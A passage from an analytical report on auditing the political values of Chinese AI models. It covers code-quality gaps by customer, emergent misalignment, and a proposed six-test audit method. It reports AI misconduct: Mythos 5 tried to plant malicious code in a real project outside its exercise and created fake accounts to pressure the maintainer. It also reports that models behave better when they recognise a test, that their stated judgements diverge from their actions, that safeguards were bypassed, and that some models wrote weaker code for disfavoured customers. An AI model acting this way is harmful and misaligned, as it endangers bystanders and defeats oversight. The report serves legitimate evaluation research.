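| Failure and customers compared | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
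| Attack worked: US / Chinese contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Secrets leaked: Hong Kong group / neutral | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Attack worked despite security instruction: US contractor / neutral | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

Each gap in the original model is a little over two standard errors. If the customer made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 40 comparisons. But Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* adds that the company chose the US and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. The gaps therefore don't show how often politics affects Qwen3-Coder's programming in general.

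Hirundo argues that its retraining proves the cause lies in the model's alignment with the Communist Party. SecurityLab reports that the retraining used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions, so a change in the code gaps would suggest a real link between the political stance and the programming. The evidence for that change is uneven. A gap can lose statistical significance without shrinking by a significant amount. The contractor gap fell by 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that change is about 7 points if the four groups of apps are treated as separate samples, so chance could explain it. The Hong Kong gap went from 10 points to −4, a change more than twice its standard error.

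The retrained model also wrote safer code for neutral customers, so the retraining did more than remove a political reaction. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen3-Coder trained for just as long on ordinary conversations, because Casademunt and colleagues found that such training can also reduce censorship, and it might change the code gaps too.

After the retraining, one difference remained between the US contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo attributes it to the type of organisation, not the country. Defence work may lead the model to write longer or more complicated programs, which leave more room for mistakes. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the original model wrote poor code for everyone, since attacks succeeded against 59% of the apps it wrote even for the Chinese contractor.

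Hirundo acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether anyone intended the gaps. A developer could have trained them in deliberately, but the model could also have associated certain customers with hostile or unreliable descriptions in its training text. SecurityLab reported on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on the original findings. A replication on many tasks, chosen before seeing any results, would be more informative than further tests of the same task.

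For a value audit, the main question is whether a model treats Beijing's opponents worse across unrelated work. CrowdStrike and Hirundo both found weaker code for some customers that Beijing opposes. This is some evidence of such treatment by R1 and Qwen3-Coder, though programming is only one kind of work. Kimi showed a strong political stance, but its code stayed the same for a US agency.

### General questions unconnected with China

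There is little evidence about whether a Chinese model's restrictions predict its views on ordinary moral or political questions. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) provide some of the broadest evidence in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked models, in the six official languages of the United Nations, to describe many politically important people, then analysed whether each description was morally favourable. If one model describes a Brazilian trade unionist more warmly than another does, the difference may reflect their political outlooks, even though the question doesn't mention China.

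Models from different world regions gave different assessments, and a single model's assessments changed with the prompt language. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models split into internationally and domestically focused groups. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creator's worldview.

That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. Developers in one region tend to use similar training text and serve similar customers, so regional differences can arise without anyone passing on a worldview. The division among Chinese models suggests that the intended market may matter, since all their developers are subject to the same national rules. How a model describes a politician also may not predict how it would respond when a user asks whether to report a colleague or how a family should divide an inheritance.

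Foreign policy provides another small test. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to make hawkish recommendations on deterrence, crises, alliances and intervention. It says other Chinese models share this tendency, but its initial study of seven models included only one from China, Qwen2. A preference for escalation also isn't an obvious extension of the official line, since China's government usually presents its foreign policy as peaceful. Martorell and colleagues' test of requests to gain power also covered a general question, but its comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive.

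None of these studies tests whether models that restrict Chinese topics more strongly also answer unrelated questions differently. That test would need many models from the same country, because differences in language, market and training text between countries could also produce such a correlation. Without it, a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is a poor basis for predicting its views on family, punishment or fairness.

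### How narrow training can change other behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can still change its behavior outside that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared in a control experiment that presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

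The code was identical in both cases, so the model must also have learned something about why the assistant was writing it. Giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user fits a malicious assistant, while giving it to a security student fits a helpful one. Training that makes the model more likely to act as a malicious assistant will also affect its other answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this explanation inside a model. The researchers found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training and existed before any of it. When they removed these directions throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a copy that had not been trained on the harmful examples raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. The harmful training therefore seems to have strengthened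 an existing character instead of creating a new one. Spreading the same number of bad examples across more subjects also made the misalignment broader, perhaps because a bad character is then the simplest thing the examples have in common.

The effect also appears outside code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Although the training was about money, the model's score on a separate test of honesty also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

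Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that this broad damage varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict where it will appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual misalignment score changes substantially with the judge or the cut-off, and that it doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers don't yet know why narrow training generalises so widely.

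Political training could spread in a similar way. Training a model to deny the deaths of June 1989 might change only what it writes about that event, or it might make the model act more like an assistant that hides facts for a government. In the second case, the model should also become less candid about the Kent State shootings or an industrial accident in Germany. The *R1dacted* experiment found some spread, since 30 censored answers about Taiwan affected answers on other Chinese political subjects. But Qwen's neutral answers about Western countries suggest that its training did not make it produce propaganda in general.

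CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation for R1's weaker code. It proposes that pro-Party training unintentionally linked names such as Falun Gong with negative qualities, and that the model then behaved worse when those names appeared. It thinks R1 is unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code. The emergent misalignment explanation is plausible, but a learned association between certain names and bad behaviour is narrower than the effect Betley and colleagues found, which appeared on questions unrelated to the training. R1 wrote code of ordinary quality when no customer was named. Testing its honesty on subjects unrelated to China would be a better check for a broad change.

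Removing a restriction can also have side effects. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) examines unlearning as another possible cause of emergent misalignment. Hirundo used a form of unlearning on Qwen3-Coder, so an evaluator should compare the original and modified models on honesty and safety, as well as on politics and programming.

### Rules and reasons in training

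A developer can train a model to follow a rule with or without explaining what the rule is for. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines firm rules with explained reasons. One argument for explanations is that no list of rules covers every situation, and a model that has learned a rule's purpose may be able to apply the rule to new cases. But if the model learns the wrong purpose, it could make mistakes in just as many new cases.

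The security-course experiment is indirect evidence that the implied reason matters, because the same code led to different behaviour when its purpose changed. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiment, training on a character's outlook had more effect than training on the character's answers. This also suggests that the reason matters, but the amount of training differed too. Neither experiment compares a rule alone with the same rule plus an explanation.

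A model may also state a rule without following it. In one run published by Booz Allen, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 stated a rule against helping with military systems in its reasoning, then wrote the requested air-defence code anyway. It had evidently learned to state the rule more reliably than to follow it. The code had more flaws than usual, but a single run can't show whether the rule caused them.

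Researchers could test directly whether explaining a restriction extends it to other topics and tasks. They would train two copies of one model to decline the same questions about June 1989. One copy's examples would also explain that criticism of any government can threaten public order. The other's would include neutral text instead, so that both copies receive the same amount of training. The researchers would then ask both copies about Kent State and have them edit a history lesson. If only the copy trained on the explanation became evasive, the explanation would have extended the restriction beyond the subject of the examples.

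## What a value audit should test and report

A value audit is an evaluation that reports which values a model acts on and how widely they hold. An auditor has to combine several tests, because at least two of the five sources can produce the same result on any single test. The order of the tests matters because an early result can change the meaning of a later one. For instance, if a filter is blocking answers, a large difference between the model's responses to questions about China and about France may be due only to the filter.

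### Six tests in order

Before starting, the auditor should write down the questions, the languages, the categories of reply and how large a difference will count as a finding. Choosing these after seeing the answers makes chance differences look real.

1. Compare routes. Put every question to the developer's service and to a downloaded copy, several times each, with web search off. Record the version, system prompt and precision of both. Use the downloaded copy for the remaining tests.
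2. Sort the replies. Label each one accurate, steered, evasive or refused, and report all four shares for each language.
3. Swap referents. Ask matching questions about a democracy and about another authoritarian country, such as France and Vietnam. Report the rates as well as the gaps.
4. Test for withheld knowledge. List the facts missing from the answers and try to draw them out with other questions, or after a run of truthful answers on unrelated subjects. If a fact never appears, supply a document that contains it and see whether the model uses it.
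5. Examine the internal activity. Look for a pattern that separates steered answers from accurate ones, check it on a subject left out of the search, then remove it. Remove some unrelated patterns too, for comparison, and look at what else changes.
6. Try new topics and tasks. Have the model edit, translate, summarise and write code where the politics is incidental, and set some of the tasks in other countries.

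An auditor who can't run all six tests should drop the fifth before the sixth. The fifth test, removing a pattern, helps explain how a model produces a behaviour, but only the sixth is designed to find the untargeted cases that distinguish a learned value from an imposed constraint.

The table gives the result that each source would most naturally produce.

| Test | Service filter | Refusal training | Training towards steered answers | Pretraining text | Value disposition |
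|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Blocks vanish on a local copy | Refusals remain | Official line remains | Slant remains | Tendency remains |
| Kinds of reply | Blocks and withdrawn answers | Refusals, often in set wording | Few refusals, many steered answers | Few refusals, more slant in the censored language | Any mixture |
| Referents | Depends on trigger words | Large gap for the targeted country | Large gap for the targeted country | Gap for countries with a controlled press | Similar treatment of cases the value treats alike |
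| Withheld knowledge | Local copy simply answers | Facts recoverable | Facts mostly recoverable | Famous facts recoverable, obscure ones missing | Facts recoverable, similar omissions elsewhere |
| Internal activity | Nothing to find | Removing a pattern ends refusals on the topic | Removing a pattern changes answers on the topic | Slant may have no single pattern | Removing a pattern changes behaviour on many subjects |
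| New topics and tasks | Blocks wherever triggers appear | Little beyond close look-alikes | Official line on trained subjects | Slant wherever the text was slanted | Similar choices in unrelated work |

Real models won't match the table exactly. The effects of narrow training can spread to related subjects, as they did in the *R1dacted* experiment, so a little spread in the last row is weak evidence of a value. The columns for steered answers and pretraining text are also very similar, so an audit can easily fail to separate those two sources.

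### An invented case

The model and all the numbers in this example are invented. Model H is an open-weight model from a Chinese company, which has published the finished version but not the pretrained one. The auditor has 200 questions about sensitive events in China, 200 matching questions about Vietnam, and 200 about France. Human readers sort the replies.

| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
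| Routes, in Chinese | The service refuses or blocks 64 of 200 questions, the local copy refuses 6 | A filter adds 29 percentage points |
| Kinds of reply, local copy | 110 of 200 answers steered in Chinese, 50 of 200 in English | Refusal training explains little |
| Referents, in Chinese | 55% steered for China, 12% for Vietnam, 4% for France | No general tendency to protect governments |
| Withheld knowledge | 41 of 50 missing facts appear after unrelated truthful answers | The model knows most of what it omits |
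| Internal activity | Removing one pattern cuts steering on China from 55% to 20%, and on Vietnam from 12% to 10% | The pattern mostly concerns China |
| New tasks | It softens 38 of 100 history passages about China and 5 of 100 about other countries. Its code has flaws in 84 of 400 apps for Tibetan customers and 78 of 400 for neutral ones | The slant reaches editing, with no clear effect on code |

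The gap between China and Vietnam is 43 points, about ten times its standard error of 4.2 points, so the choice of questions can't explain it. The gap in the code is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2.8, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of the Tibetan customers to 7 points against them. The test would probably have detected strong hostility to Beijing's opponents but might have missed mild hostility.

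Two explanations of the steering remain. The company may have trained Model H on official answers, or the model may have absorbed the official account from Chinese text. Either could make the steering stronger in Chinese. The 12% for Vietnam could be a side effect of post-training or the result of friendly coverage of Vietnam in China's state media. Both explanations allow the model to know the missing facts, and either process could leave a pattern in its internal activity.

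The pretrained version would help decide between the two explanations. If it completed unfinished sentences about these events with the official account about as often as the finished model does, the pretraining text alone would be enough to explain the slant. If it gave that account much less often, something in post-training must have added to the slant. Without the pretrained version, the auditor has to report both possibilities.

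#### Wording the finding

A finding should identify what the auditor tested, how often the behaviour occurred and which explanations remain. For Model H it might read:

> We ran the downloaded weights of Model H at 16-bit precision with no system prompt and asked 200 questions in Chinese about sensitive events in China. The model gave steered answers to 55% of them (95% interval 48% to 62%). When we asked in English, the figure was 25%. For matching questions in Chinese about other countries, it was 12% for Vietnam and 4% for France. The developer's own service also blocks many of the questions about China. The model can state most of the facts it omits. It also softened history lessons about China, but rarely those about other countries. We found no clear effect on its code and no general disposition to protect governments. Training on official answers, slanted pretraining text or both could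 explain these results, but we can't tell from our tests whether anyone intended the steering.

The audit report should not say "Model H holds the Communist Party's values", because a buyer would then expect the same slant in unrelated work, where the audit didn't find it. It also should not say "The government censored Model H", because none of the six tests can establish that it did.

### When judgement and conduct diverge

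An auditor shouldn't rely on a model's answer about what it would do, even though asking takes less effort than setting it a task and watching. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows why. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

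Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

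When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue instead of asking, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section that told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs. Auditors relying on interviews would have credited Mythos 5 with a concern for bystanders that its behavior didn't show.

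Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

The study covers only hacking exercises, so it can't show how often a model's political judgements differ from its conduct. But there is a hint that they do, since Qwen3-32B rejected about four fifths of its own untruthful answers when they were presented as another model's. An auditor could ask a model whether a school lesson on June 1989 should mention the deaths, then have it edit such a lesson in a separate conversation. If its answer and its edit conflict, the edit is better evidence of how the model will behave on real tasks.

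### What can distort the results

**Automated judges.** In Frank's set of 96 answers, the human reader found about 15 politically evasive, and Gemini flagged 14 of those among its 43. If the reader was right, Gemini caught 93% of the evasive answers (*s*) but also flagged 29 of the other 81, or 36% (*f*). An auditor who knows both rates can correct the judge's figure:

true share = (share the judge flags − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

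With these rates, a model that never evaded a question would appear to evade 36% of them. The errors also shrink real differences, so if one model evades questions 10 percentage points more often than another, the measured difference would be only about 6 points.

The two rates depend on the answers being judged, so an auditor has to measure them on a sample from the model under test. The human reader regarded about half of Gemini's false alarms as partly factual. Frank found near-perfect agreement among the judges on Tiananmen, but two- or three-way splits on questions about Uyghurs. Broad categories are safer, since Gemini and the reader agreed on 87.5% of answers with three categories and 54% with eight. Some models also refuse to judge political answers, which limits the choice of judge.

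**Recognising the test.** A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5's output mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Output from Anthropic's newer models mentioned it much more often, and those models attacked outsiders far less. The researchers can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

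Suppose a model gives steered answers in 10% of runs, recognises the test in 60% of runs, and never steers when it does. All the steering then comes from the other 40% of runs, where the rate is 25%. An auditor can report the 25% too, but only as a rough guide, because models don't always write down their suspicions. It also helps to use realistic tasks and to avoid forcing yes-or-no answers, because forcing them made models reason more about what the examiner expected.

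An audit should report a separate figure for each language, because an average depends heavily on which languages the auditor includes. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, an average of about 17%. CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. If the figures for those languages are close to zero, including them would roughly halve the average. A company should give most weight to the languages its customers use.

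**Treating one standpoint as neutral.** Ozerov's scale takes a Western liberal standpoint, so agreeing with an official Chinese position counts as a pro-China lean. But some official positions are true, such as that extreme poverty in China has fallen enormously since the 1980s. A model that denied this could score as less pro-China than an accurate one, so the lowest score on such a scale isn't necessarily the most honest.

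An auditor can reduce this problem by scoring facts separately from questions of principle, and by using readers with different political views. Comparing countries also helps. If answers that favour a government's authority lose the same number of points whichever country they concern, that penalty cancels out when the auditor subtracts a model's score for France from its score for China.

### Closed models and a constraint from outside China

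An auditor without access to the weights can still sort replies, swap referents, look for withheld facts and set new tasks. Some results give evidence about the weights, such as a specific fact that no search or hidden prompt supplied, or an accurate answer that appears and then disappears. But the auditor can't trace most refusals to a particular layer of the system, so the finding should describe the service's behavior, give the date and access route of the test, and leave open what the model values.

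Outsiders have learned more about Anthropic's restrictions on hacking, because the company let testers work without its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the company deploys cyber safeguards with models on general release, such as Fable 5, but disabled them for AISI's exercise. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

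To find out whether Claude models avoid hacking strangers because of a value, an auditor would first compare their behavior with the safeguards on and off. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of a rival's model, provides only the half with safeguards on. Simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while none of the attacks succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Claude's protection as a whole therefore worked better. But without results for the same attacks on unfiltered Claude models, an auditor can't tell whether the safeguards or the weights stopped them.

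AISI's experiments cover most of the remaining tests, since they ran with the safeguards off:

- The researchers read the models' full written reasoning as well as their actions, so they could sort attempts that failed from attacks the models chose not to make.
- Their additions to the summary worked like a change of referent, turning a possibly fictional target into a real stranger, and Mythos 5 attacked just as often.
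- Lack of ability doesn't explain the cases where Mythos 5 held back, because it wrote and submitted malicious code in others.
- Nobody outside Anthropic could examine the weights, and written reasoning is only a partial substitute.
- Across the 100 new exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

The two zeros have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 didn't proceed, its reasoning mostly referred to harm or to the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results from its software tools as fabricated.

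An auditor could reasonably report that Mythos 5, without safeguards, has no reliable disposition to spare bystanders during hacking exercises. If a Claude model behaves well on the public service, that wouldn't contradict this finding, because the filter may be responsible. The finding also doesn't extend to Mythos 5's conduct in other kinds of work, which AISI didn't test.

### How public bodies test for political content

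CAISI has published the best-known official tests of Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). An audit should report the underlying rates along with a ratio like this, since four times 2% is a much smaller problem than four times 20%. The later figures for Kimi K2 Thinking are more useful because they give a rate for each language, but a difference between languages can't by itself show whether the behavior comes from a filter or from the model's weights.

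For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the weights on rented cloud hardware. It used the settings and system prompt that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of the company's benchmark results to check for errors. This was a good way to separate the model from DeepSeek's service, although the recommended prompt could still affect the answers. The published evaluation covers only ability and cost, so it can't show how much of V4's frequent refusal of political questions comes from the weights.

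CAISI's assessments of two newer Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, concern hacking. CAISI published the first, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), jointly with AISI in July, and the second in September.

The US State and Commerce Departments have also used a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to measure how closely models follow Beijing's talking points, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. In April 2025, a House committee reported that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses to suit the Communist Party. The committee blamed both automated filtering and biases built into the model, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The committee identified the right two layers, but a single figure for both doesn't show how much of this behavior would remain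 in a downloaded copy.

#### The House chairmen's report

American companies mostly need to know about the downloaded copy. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based infrastructure, where an assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Alibaba's own filter wouldn't apply to those conversations.

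In their foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee, the chairmen distinguish a model from a service. They warn that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, each of which carries the original's training and behaviour. This is true of behaviour that comes from the weights, unless the adaptation has changed it, but not of behaviour that came from the developer's filter. Airbnb's customised Qwen may therefore behave differently from both Alibaba's chatbot and the weights Alibaba published, so an auditor would have to test Airbnb's version.

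According to the report, Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is plausible, since an evaluation that counts only refusals would miss most steering. But the concern applies equally to models from elsewhere, such as Mistral Medium, which denied the Xinjiang camps when asked in Chinese.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. This suggests that the guidance is in the weights, because an adapted copy runs without the original developer's filter.

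#### Federal purchasing

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

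An audit can measure a slant, but it can't establish whether the slant was intentional, which this rule depends on. The order also lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding the weights. A slant learned in training won't appear in the system prompt, which contains the instructions a service adds. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so an evaluator who tested only for that could pass a model with a strong slant on something else.

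NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through USAi, a General Services Administration platform. If those evaluations include political questions, CAISI could run open-weight models itself, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compare them with the service an agency would use. For closed models, it would need the vendor to provide access with the filters off.
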